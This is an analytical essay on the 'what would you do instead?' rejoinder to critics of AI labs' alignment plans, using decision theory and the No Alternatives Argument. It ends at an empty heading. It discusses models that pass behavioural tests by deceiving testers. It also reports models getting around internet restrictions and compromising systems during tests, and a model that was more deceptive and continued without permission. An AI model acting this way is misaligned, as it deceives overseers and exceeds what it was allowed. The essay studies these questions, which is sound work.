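# The "what would you do instead?" rejoinder to critics of AI companies' alignment strategies

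## The question and the argument behind it

"What would you do instead?" is a common reply to people who criticise how AI companies plan to keep their most powerful systems safe. Sometimes the person asking wants to know. Often, though, they use the question as a rejoinder, to discount the criticism on the grounds that the critic has no better option and the company may as well carry on. People who use it this way seldom spell out the argument behind it.

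The plans in dispute concern alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In the Fortune article *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Jeremy Kahn (2022) describes the problem as the difficulty of making sure that an AI system does what humans want it to do. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to do this for very powerful systems. That admission gives the rejoinder some force, because if the critics don't know either, it is natural to ask what their criticism is meant to achieve.

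An early exchange of this kind took place in December 2022, a few months after OpenAI published its alignment plan. The critics were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that was working on alignment before OpenAI existed. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, Rob Bensinger (2022) wrote up a point for his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They disagreed with OpenAI's approach but praised the company for having a plan and publishing it, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. (Yudkowsky's impression was that neither had one, even in secret.) Bensinger wrote that a plan matters because it forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that they conflict or are out of date. They also challenged readers to write their own critiques of OpenAI's plan before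 Yudkowsky and Soares published one, but did not ask them for a better plan.

In the comments, one person was happy to see OpenAI get the credit but did not expect the plan to work as stated and hoped for a better one. Another turned to the critics and asked, "What's MIRI's current plan?" This commenter couldn't remember, and knew only that MIRI had moved away from "agent foundations", its older programme of mathematical work on how a reasoning agent should function.

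MIRI answered that it had no plan ("we don't currently have one"). It had committed fully to a set of research directions between 2017 and 2020, had concluded in late 2020 that these were moving too slowly, and was now helping to fund any idea with "even a tiny scrap of hope". MIRI also gave a reason why this should not count against it, saying that a plan is crucial for organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can), and that it was not advancing that work. A second reader put this more briefly, writing "MIRI isn't developing an AGI." Someone immediately objected that MIRI did want to build a friendly AI eventually, and that it seemed relevant anyway what MIRI would do if someone else were about to build an AGI.

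### What the companies propose

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, sets out a three-part plan and describes its method as "iterative, empirical". Researchers train a model, test how it behaves, correct the faults they find and repeat this with the next model.

The argument starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. RLHF had already worked fairly well on the models of the time. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, and people preferred its answers to those of a model a hundred times larger. The extra training took under 2% of the computing used to train the original GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. InstructGPT still made things up and did not reliably refuse harmful tasks.

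RLHF depends on people being able to judge the answers, and for harder tasks they can't. OpenAI's next step is therefore to train models that help people judge. In one experiment, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws in the summaries on average.

Critics mostly argue about the last part. Leike and his co-authors wrote that there was no known solution to alignment that keeps working however capable AI systems become, and that finding one was likely to be very difficult. They proposed building an AI system that does alignment research faster and better than people do, and having it look for a solution. In July 2023 OpenAI put this proposal at the centre of a new project called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured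 to date and gave it four years. The aim was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system able to do alignment research about as well as human experts, which would then help to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work).

Leike explained the details to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would hand over one type of task at a time, such as running experiments or suggesting what to try next, rather than one employee's whole job at a time, until the AI did 99% or 99.9% of the work. At 99%, the same staff could get through roughly a hundred times as much research. People would mostly check the AI's work, and Leike's case for this depends on his belief that good alignment research is much easier to recognise than to produce. He expected the first automated researcher to work out how to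 align the next version of itself, which would carry on from there, rather than to solve alignment for superintelligence on its own.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the same empirical outlook but is less committed to any one route. Anthropic described its research plans as short-term bets it was prepared to change, and quoted the saying that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". It sorted possible futures by how hard safety turns out to be. If existing techniques are nearly enough, Anthropic's work matters little. If the problem is hard but soluble, its research may help to solve it. If the problem is essentially unsolvable, the company's job is to collect the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions can prevent anyone from building the dangerous systems. On paper, Anthropic's plan therefore allows for stopping. But Anthropic also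 wrote that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, which could make it hard to tell when to stop.

### The complaint that the question answers

Most of the serious objections to these plans rest on the same worry, that methods shown to work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones, perhaps when it is too late to iterate. OpenAI listed this possibility among the limitations of its own plan. It wrote that if AI progress brings major discontinuities, most of the lessons from models like InstructGPT "might not be directly useful". It also acknowledged that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

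One of the comments on Bensinger's post gives a mechanism. Developers select models by their behaviour. Suppose a model is intelligent enough to know that developers are testing it, and that behaving well is its only way to get released. Then it will behave well whether or not it shares their goals, and

P(behaves well | aligned) ≈ P(behaves well | misaligned).

When the two probabilities are equal, the likelihood ratio is one, and the tester learns nothing from good behaviour about which kind of model this is. With a weak model, which can't work out that anyone is testing it, the probabilities differ and the test is informative. So behavioural tests would stop providing evidence at about the level of capability where people most need it. This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it covers only evidence from behaviour. Leike's plan includes some replies. He told Filan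 that he wanted checks that play no part in training, such as examining a model's internal workings for signs of deceit, and that his team could train deceptive models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them. It is still an open question whether such checks would catch a system more capable than the people running them.

*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (2022), one of the longer answers to the December challenge, describes the same worry in terms of how much more capable each model is than the last. An assistant with an IQ of 100, so to speak, might find a technique that aligns a system with an IQ of 102 but have nothing useful to offer for one with an IQ of 200, and the next model a company trains might be that second system. The essay also lists six things that have to go right for the plan to work. It rates OpenAI's published posts as adequate on the first, building an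 AI assistant, inadequate on making sure that the assistant works mainly on alignment, and unclear on how anyone would evaluate what it proposes. It found nothing in the posts on the other three, which include deciding when it is safe to scale up to a stronger assistant.

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) worried that errors would accumulate. If humans align system B, B aligns C and C aligns D, the result is "at best a large game of telephone", with something lost at every step. A long unsigned reply under the article is almost certainly Leike's, since its author withdraws a claim that Leike had made on Twitter. He answered that if B merely suggests a technique and humans then use it on C, humans are still aligning C. He compared OpenAI's plan to writing the first compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). Programmers write a minimal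 compiler and use it to build the next, rather than writing a modern one in raw machine code.

That deals with the telephone game reasonably well if humans can tell good suggestions from bad ones, so the argument again depends on the belief that checking is easier than producing. Neither camp thinks experience so far has settled the matter. Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

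### Four things the question can mean

People have different purposes when they ask critics what they would do instead, and much of the bad temper around the question comes from one side misreading the other's purpose.

Many people who ask the question want an answer. After the Superalignment announcement, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained that the plan didn't look much better than "let's hope the AI figures it out". Alex Lawsen, who liked the plan, asked what else OpenAI could have said in a post of that length to reassure Habryka, and added that it was "Not a rhetorical question". Habryka said he would have liked an admission that it will be extremely hard to tell whether the project has succeeded, and that AI could become dangerous long before it becomes useful for safety research. He struggled to go further, and compared the task to deciding what short blog post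 Einstein should have written before he came up with relativity. Anyone who could write that post would already have done most of the work on the theory. Mowshowitz describes a similar exchange between Julian Hazell and Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture and one of the plan's harshest critics. Hazell asked what OpenAI could feasibly do that would improve Leahy's opinion, and Leahy called it a good question and wanted time to think. In a field this young, a competent critic may have nothing to propose.

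Other people use the question to claim that the present plan is the best one available. Mowshowitz offered a version on OpenAI's behalf, without much enthusiasm, suggesting that perhaps every approach contains impossible steps and this one is "the least impossible option". Leike made a sharper argument in his reply to Mowshowitz. If the smartest humans could solve the hard problem, then an AI as smart as they are should be able to solve it too, and if they could not, then no plan that relies on humans can succeed either. Handing the job to the AI therefore appears to lose nothing. But this argument compares humans and the AI only as problem-solvers and takes for granted that the AI is honest, which the critics doubt. Leike himself warned in the same reply that an AI could gain undue power by doing alignment research in bad faith. The argument also leaves out the option of not building the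 system, because it compares only ways of solving alignment.

Showing that a plan is the best available does little to show that it is good. One commenter under Bensinger's post suspected that OpenAI's alignment team had to choose between using language models for its research and falling behind once AI took over AI research in general. He said that in that position he might write a similar plan, but he would be much more pessimistic about it, because someone with only one option "shouldn't expect it to be particularly good".

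The question can also shift the burden of proof from the company, which had to show that its plan is safe enough, to the critic, who now has to show that something else would be safer. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, posted on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem* on 5 December 2022, Leike wrote that the burden of proof is "always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned". *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan* quotes the line with approval, but suggests that perhaps people who predict sudden jumps in capability should have to produce evidence for them. It concludes that, with stakes this high, it is still reasonable to ask for evidence against a jump before anyone does something irreversible. Leike's rule doesn't rule out the rejoinder, because it is about systems. A defender can accept it for every model the company trains and still insist that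 a critic of the whole programme name a better one.

Lastly, some people use the question to deny that the critic has any standing to object, whatever the merits of the plan. No clear example turned up in the December 2022 discussion, but the copy of the challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum drew a related argument about what critics owe the companies they criticise. One reader asked why MIRI hadn't shown the companies a draft first. Another said that a well-regarded writer, whose job this apparently was, owed readers a higher standard than the usual forum post and should have contacted the companies. Bensinger answered that the world does better when informed people can criticise AGI companies without a lot of friction, and he offered to edit the post if Anthropic or DeepMind showed that he was wrong. A further comment criticised the companies instead, on the grounds that cooperative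 people probably shouldn't be founding for-profit AGI companies on their own initiative. These disputes were about manners and care, and nobody told MIRI to keep quiet until it had a plan. But they do depend on who is speaking, as a denial of standing does. So does the reply that MIRI isn't developing an AGI, which places the duty to have a plan on whoever creates the risk.

One way to tell how the question is meant is to imagine the critic answering "I have no idea". A sincere asker would be disappointed. Someone who believes the plan is the best available would become a little more confident in it, and someone who wanted to shift the burden of proof would consider the matter closed. Someone who denies the critic's standing would not care what the answer was.

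### The argument, reconstructed

The interesting cases are the middle two, since there the question stands in for an argument. No defender of the companies seems to have set that argument out whole, so the version below is a reconstruction from parts, and nobody is committed to all of it:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever this company does.
2. Developers can work out alignment only by iterating on frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time.
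3. A criticism should change a plan only if it points to a better feasible option.

So criticisms that come without an alternative carry little weight.

Premise 1 implies that a company that stops on its own prevents nothing, and premise 2 implies that it is no use waiting for theorists to work out safe AI on paper before anyone builds it. That leaves some form of the present plan, and premise 3 rules out any objection that applies to every form of it. But premise 1 covers only what one company can achieve. Several companies or governments might achieve more by agreeing to slow down together, so a defender also needs the stronger claim that no such agreement is feasible.

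Leike is the clearest source for premise 1. One objection to automating alignment research is that it would also speed up AI development in general. In his December 2022 essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Leike answered that "Automated ML research will happen anyway" (ML is machine learning, the technique behind current AI). He told Filan that a system smart enough to do the work "will definitely happen", and that a lot of people were working hard on it. Mowshowitz was baffled to find the essay's claim in a piece about optimism and thought it an argument for deep pessimism, but it can support the rejoinder even if he is right about that.

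The strength of the argument depends on who is making it. In his reply to Mowshowitz, Leike wrote of AI doing machine-learning research that "This will happen without us", where "us" meant the Superalignment team. For a team inside OpenAI, the claim was almost trivially true, because the rest of OpenAI was working to make it happen. A commenter on the 2022 challenge had already guessed something similar. He could make sense of the plan only by supposing that the alignment team alone endorsed it, had no power over the colleagues who were making the models more capable, and wanted to make the best of research that would go ahead regardless. OpenAI as a company can't use the same defense, because for the company premise 1 is a prediction about its rivals, which is much more doubtful.

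Premise 2 has the most explicit backing. Anthropic said a major reason it exists is that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", partly because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that by trying to align highly capable systems "we can learn what works and what doesn't". A later OpenAI statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, contrasts this approach with "working backward from hypothetical end states", but acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the field finally had an approach "that we can actually iterate on". Most of these statements are weaker than the premise, which says that experimenting on big models is the only way to learn, not just the best. Anthropic also says in the document quoted above that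 theoretical work has a place. The rejoinder depends on the stronger claim, because if experiment is merely the best way to learn, a critic could reasonably ask for more theory and slower building.

The companies have written almost nothing about premise 3. The closest statement comes from Sherjil Ozair, an AI researcher who was defending Sutskever's relentless optimism on Twitter in July 2023. John Trent had written that aligning superintelligence might well be beyond our present level of technology, and that he saw no reason in advance to think it could be solved soon. Ozair granted that this was "probably 'right'" and added, "But what's the value of this?" He thought it was better to believe wrongly that the problem can be solved in four years than to believe it impossible and not try. This is in the spirit of premise 3, because Ozair sets aside a criticism he thinks is likely true on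 the grounds that it leads to nothing anyone could do. But he was talking about the frame of mind in which people manage hard things, not proposing a rule for when a company should revise its plans.

Leike's reply under Mowshowitz's article comes closest to stating the whole argument. He wrote that automated AI research will happen anyway, and that "the best we can do" is be ready to use it for alignment as soon as it starts. He added that the work needs "grounding in real-world empirical data". These statements cover premise 1, much of premise 2, and the claim to have found the best available option. Leike did not state the rule about criticism and does not seem to have followed it. He answered Mowshowitz's objections one at a time and on their merits. When Mowshowitz denied that alignment is fundamentally a machine-learning problem, without offering a rival plan, Leike conceded that his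 original statement had been too strong and said that he regretted it.

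## When a criticism can change a decision without naming an alternative

Mowshowitz didn't need to offer a replacement for Leike to withdraw his claim. According to premise 3, plans are different because a company that drops its plan has to do something else, so a criticism should change the plan only if it points to something better.

A critic needs to name an alternative only when claiming that a plan is worse than some other plan. The critic can also argue that the plan is not good enough by judging it against a standard, such as the highest chance of disaster that anyone should accept. For example, a lift inspector who finds a frayed cable can close the lift without designing a replacement.

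A criticism that names no alternative can still affect which option a company chooses. This matters because a defender might reply that the company has to choose between options in the end, and that a judgement which doesn't affect the choice is pointless.

### A worked example

Suppose a company thinks its plan has a 0.8 probability of success and waiting has a 0.6 probability (the numbers are invented), so it decides to go ahead. Then a critic finds a flaw in the plan, perhaps a safety test that a deceptive model could pass, and the company lowers its 0.8 to 0.5. Waiting is now the better choice. The critic didn't need to propose an alternative, because the company had already considered waiting and had ranked it second only by overrating its plan.

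If waiting were worth only 0.3, perhaps because someone more careless would build the system in the meantime, the same criticism would not change the choice. The company would still go ahead, since 0.5 is more than 0.3, but it would be less optimistic about the outcome.

In general, a criticism changes the decision when

V(plan, after the criticism) < V(best other option already available),

where V is how good the company expects an option to be, and the options include not acting at all. So the rejoinder succeeds only if every option already available, including not acting, still ranks below the criticised plan. If the critic has no answer to "what would you do instead?", that shows only that the list of options hasn't grown. The defender still has to go back through the old list with the new numbers.

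Some criticisms lower every number on the list. If the critic's point is that alignment is harder than anyone thought, the plan might fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and waiting from 0.6 to 0.4, and the company should still go ahead. The rejoinder therefore works better against general pessimism than against a complaint about one particular test. (Even general pessimism does little harm to the option of never building the system, which doesn't need alignment to work.)

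The example also ignores that some failures are worse than others. Suppose, as before, that waiting succeeds with probability 0.3, and that success scores 1 and catastrophe scores 0. Suppose also that a failed plan always ends in catastrophe, but that people sometimes get another try after a failed wait, so that a failed wait is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. That is less than 0.8 but more than 0.5, so the criticism now changes the decision. A defender could answer that a failed wait is worth nothing, because the careless builder causes the same catastrophe. That may be right, but the defender has to support it, and the critic's lack of a plan is no evidence for it.

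Even when the company rightly goes ahead, the criticism may change how hard it should look for something better. Suppose a search has a 0.2 chance of finding an option that would succeed with probability 0.7. If the company gives its own plan a 0.8 chance of success, the search adds nothing, because the company wouldn't use what it found. If the criticism lowers that estimate to 0.5, the search adds 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04 to the chance of success, so the criticism has made "what would you do instead?" worth asking.

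Both sides also have to compare a plan with what would happen without it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, by a self-described alignment pessimist, argues that anyone who thinks an international stop would do harm should compare it with what happens by default if countries don't coordinate, rather than with a more attractive scenario, such as countries cooperating later with the help of smarter AI. Critics can make the same mistake when they compare a company's plan with a world in which everyone is careful.

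### The best case for the rejoinder

The best argument for the rejoinder is that standards often depend on an unstated comparison. Imagine a patient who will certainly die without an operation that 40% of patients survive. Under a hospital rule against operations with less than a 90% survival rate, this patient would die. Someone who says that 40% is terrible odds is right but hasn't helped the patient. Many defenders think AI is in roughly this position, because they believe that somebody will build it whatever the careful companies do.

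Criticizing a plan is also easier than writing one. Any plan for an unsolved problem will have holes, and finding one may take an afternoon when the plan took months to write. If every objection could stop a project, few projects would start. Asking critics for an alternative helps show which of them have thought about the trade-offs, so it is a reasonable way to decide whose comments to read first. But an objection that took an afternoon can still be correct, and the effort behind it doesn't determine whether an estimate of 0.8 should fall to 0.79 or to 0.5.

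The history of science seems to offer the rejoinder more respectable support. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that even when some facts don't fit a paradigm, the shared theory and methods that guide a field, scientists give it up only when they have another to replace it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos held in 1970 that there is no falsification "before the emergence of a better theory". Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allows, but they sensibly kept the theory until Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915. If a critic had told them in 1890 to stop using Newton's theory, it would have been fair to ask what they should use instead.

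A defender can likewise describe empirical iteration as a research programme with known weaknesses and some results, and argue that the people working on it should continue until somebody offers a better one.

This is sensible advice on what to research, but it fits the decision to authorise a dangerous act much less well. Astronomers who kept a flawed theory endangered nobody, and they could change their minds whenever something better turned up. They also had no good way of doing without a theory, and Kuhn thought that rejecting a paradigm without replacing it meant giving up on science itself. Someone deciding whether to authorise an act can always decline, and if the act goes badly enough, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. Lakatos himself didn't think a programme was entitled to support because it had no rival. He thought scientists could stick with a failing programme if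 they were honest about its record, but that journals could refuse to publish the work and foundations could refuse to fund it.

In empirical iteration, the research is partly the dangerous act itself, because the experiment consists of training and testing a frontier model. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got around internet restrictions during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, an AI platform run by another company. Researchers may well be right to keep a flawed approach when they have no better one, but they still have to show that the next experiment is safe enough to run.

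### Refusing a drug

Drug approval is a closer model for that second decision. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. She thought the evidence of its safety was too weak and kept asking the manufacturer for more. She did not have to suggest a different sedative. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew its application the following year.

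Refusing a drug also involves an implicit comparison. Patients carry on with existing treatments or with none, and the rule makes sense only if that is tolerable. Where it isn't, regulators often relax the rule. Since 1992 the FDA has had a faster route for drugs against serious illnesses, which accepts less direct evidence of benefit, and the agency's critics have long complained that patients die because approvals are slow. So the analogy helps the critics of AI companies only if leaving the system unbuilt, at least for now, is also tolerable. Defenders who accept premise 1 will say that this isn't really an option. The analogy does show that people can divide the work sensibly, with the applicant supplying the evidence and the regulator judging it without having to invent any drugs.

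Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards. By contrast, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for an emergency court order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its guardrails, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI replied that it would gladly help states write rules, provided the rules covered every AI developer and didn't single out OpenAI. This doesn't address the claim that its product is unsafe, but it makes sense if OpenAI is worried about having to stop while its rivals carry on.

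### Who has to prove what

Someone who wants to expose other people to a risk normally has to justify it to them, and they don't have to justify objecting. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, applies this to OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. In Heelan's view, OpenAI's starting position is that its RL must happen and that it will try to minimize incidents. He thinks it should instead start by guaranteeing that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and train only if it can keep that promise. He writes that any difficulty in giving this guarantee is the lab's problem.

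Mowshowitz agrees only in part. He would accept some interference with outsiders if OpenAI could easily pay for the worst possible damage and did pay. If the damage has no limit, he thinks the situation is potentially very different. This distinction seems sensible, because a company that can compensate everyone it harms has a reason to weigh the risks properly, but no company can compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

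A defender can object that holding back also puts people at risk from whoever builds the system instead. If so, both choices need justifying, but not by the critic, who is making neither choice.

What outsiders can reasonably be expected to produce also matters. OpenAI once promised a single alignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A team of six might find a serious fault, but it could hardly produce a finished alternative to OpenAI's research programme.

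OpenAI is asking Apollo to assess four claims, not to propose an alternative. Two of the claims are that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their safeguards, and that any reasoning a model did about subverting them would be detectable. Apollo could find any of the four false without knowing how to train a better model. In October two other groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Jaspreet Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI can use a finding like that whether or not it comes with a plan for aligning superintelligence.

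Insiders may not have a complete answer either. David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its rules on dangerous capabilities, wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were "not being nearly careful enough". People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he wants them to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. He also called for "new science" to keep powerful systems under control when they act on their own, so he thinks an essential part of the solution doesn't exist yet. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". Robinson can dispute whether OpenAI meets that standard without having the new science himself.

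Critics who offer no alternative should still make a claim the company can check. "This is reckless" is too vague for that, but a company told that "a model that knows it is being tested would pass this test" knows which number to revise and has some idea of how far.

### Standards the developers set themselves

Developers themselves have started to say that a system must meet a standard before they continue with it. They prefer to show this with a safety case, a method borrowed from older industries. Two papers define the standard without mentioning a rival system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as release, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not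 pose unacceptable risk.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains how engineers build such an argument. They first draw a boundary around the system, which usually includes the parts the designer controls. They then state the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, work out how likely and severe the possible harms are, reduce the risks, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The designer has to convince everyone else that it is. This work runs from the start of development until the system is retired.

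OpenAI adopted much of this language on 28 September 2026, when it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Its guidelines include written dissents, in which staff imagine in advance how a run might go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

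The principle is older than the safety cases. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying models with capabilities it classes as High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Above the higher Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the company policies it compared all set conditions for halting development if safeguards prove insufficient. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) records that Anthropic's 2025 policy, since rewritten, called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

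OpenAI has also acted on standards of this kind. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned RL run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September it halted training of its most capable models after one of them got limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October with new safeguards. OpenAI could make both decisions without a different theory of alignment, because waiting was already an option and new evidence made it look better, much as in the example with 0.8 and 0.6. Hürriyet Daily News reported that on 16 September OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If an outsider had said the same, someone would probably have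 asked what they would do instead.

But these standards are softer than a drug regulator's. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines cover only RL training and leave out the use of models inside and outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI also writes the standards and decides whether it has met them. Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them all out, but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply these engineering methods to advanced AI, because attempts soon run into unsolved scientific problems.

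The standard isn't always absolute, either. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, where it was more deceptive about what it had done and more willing to continue without permission. OpenAI was partly comparing the two models, but a company that checked only whether each model was at least as well aligned as the last would never find out whether the first was good enough.

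Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed a rule for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Leike did in 2022. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures it has published for its own models.

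A researcher at Anthropic proposed the strictest standard in an online discussion of the company's *Core views*. He wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against the pessimistic scenario, in which alignment is close to impossible. He also said that opinion at Anthropic averaged out to a roughly even spread over the possibilities, and that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying.

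Suppose "very compelling" evidence means enough to lower the probability that alignment is close to impossible from one in three to one in a hundred (the second figure is invented). The odds have to fall from 1:2 to 1:99, so the evidence has to be about fifty times as likely if alignment is feasible as if it is close to impossible. But if the worst scenarios look like the best ones for now, as *Core views* warns they may, good results from today's models have a likelihood ratio close to one, and no number of them will combine to give a factor of fifty. A critic can make this objection without having a plan. To answer it, Anthropic would have to produce better evidence or argue that the system it is building is not potentially catastrophic.

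## What the lack of a known alternative says about a plan

A defender could also offer evidence other than tests on current models. Capable people have spent years looking for ways to align powerful AI, and if none of them has found a method as good as the companies' own, that may be a reason to think the companies are on the right track.

Saying that a plan will probably work because nobody knows of an alternative goes further than advising people to pick the best of several bad options. It is a prediction about AI systems, and the fact that people have thought of only one plan so far is usually weak evidence for it. Scientists do sometimes argue, though, that a theory is true because they know of no alternative. In a post for Oxford University Press's blog, the philosophers of science Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger give the Higgs particle as an example. Physicists were fairly sure from the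 mid-1980s that it existed, long before experimenters at CERN found it, because no other model seemed able to make particle physics consistent.

### The No Alternatives Argument

The three philosophers proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014) that this way of reasoning can be sound. Their model has four variables:

- T is whether the theory is empirically adequate, which means that it agrees with all observations, past and future.
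- Y is the number of alternative theories that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. An alternative has to satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions.
- D is how difficult the problem is, given the scientists' ability and resources.
- F is whether scientists have searched for an alternative and failed to find one.

A theory of particles predicts nothing about what physicists will manage to think of, so their failure to find an alternative can't support the theory directly. It supports the theory indirectly, through what it suggests about the number of alternatives. A search is more likely to fail if there are few alternatives to find, and if there are few, the scientists who came up with this theory had fewer wrong ones to come up with instead.

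For example, suppose a theory has either no rivals or four, with equal probability, and exactly one of the possible theories is right. If scientists do no better than chance at picking the right one, their theory is certain to be right if it has no rivals and has a 0.2 probability of being right if it has four. Its overall probability of being right is therefore 0.6. If a search would miss all four rivals with probability 0.4, then finding nothing raises the probability that there are no rivals from 0.5 to about 0.71, and the probability that the theory is right from 0.60 to 0.77.

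The general proof needs five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows how many alternatives exist, the failed search says nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Extra alternatives never make a search more likely to fail, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely to fail.
4. Extra alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
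5. For at least one pair of possible values of Y, the lower number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

It follows that P(T | F) > P(T), so the failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The proof rearranges the difference between two probabilities into a sum:

P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

Here yₖ is the probability that there are k alternatives, dⱼ the probability that the difficulty is j, tₖ the chance that the theory is adequate given k alternatives, and fₖⱼ the chance that the search fails given k alternatives and difficulty j. The sum is over all i, j and k. Having fewer alternatives moves both brackets in the same direction, so no term is negative and at least one is positive. The result holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain.

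### How much support it gives

The theorem guarantees an increase, but it may be small. If the problem in the example were so hard that the search would miss all four rivals with probability 0.95, finding nothing would raise the theory's probability only from 0.60 to 0.61. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this. A failed search also supports the idea that the problem is too hard for present science, perhaps more strongly than it supports the theory.

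Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the formal argument therefore can't guarantee more than negligible support. He thinks it needs implausibly tuned starting probabilities to do better. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field, which limits where people can use the argument. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) likewise concludes that a lack of alternatives can't be shown to give significant support on its own, but can give it when combined with a good track record. According to *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), the same kind of reasoning must already have picked out theories in the same research tradition that experiments later confirmed. Particle physics had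 such a record when physicists were still looking for the Higgs boson, but alignment has none for systems far more capable than people, because nobody has built such a system.

Even substantial support may leave a theory improbable. Dardashti and Hartmann note in *Assessing Scientific Theories* that evidence raising a theory's probability from 1% to 5% confirms the theory, but that nobody should accept a theory with a probability of 5%.

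### Objections to the proof

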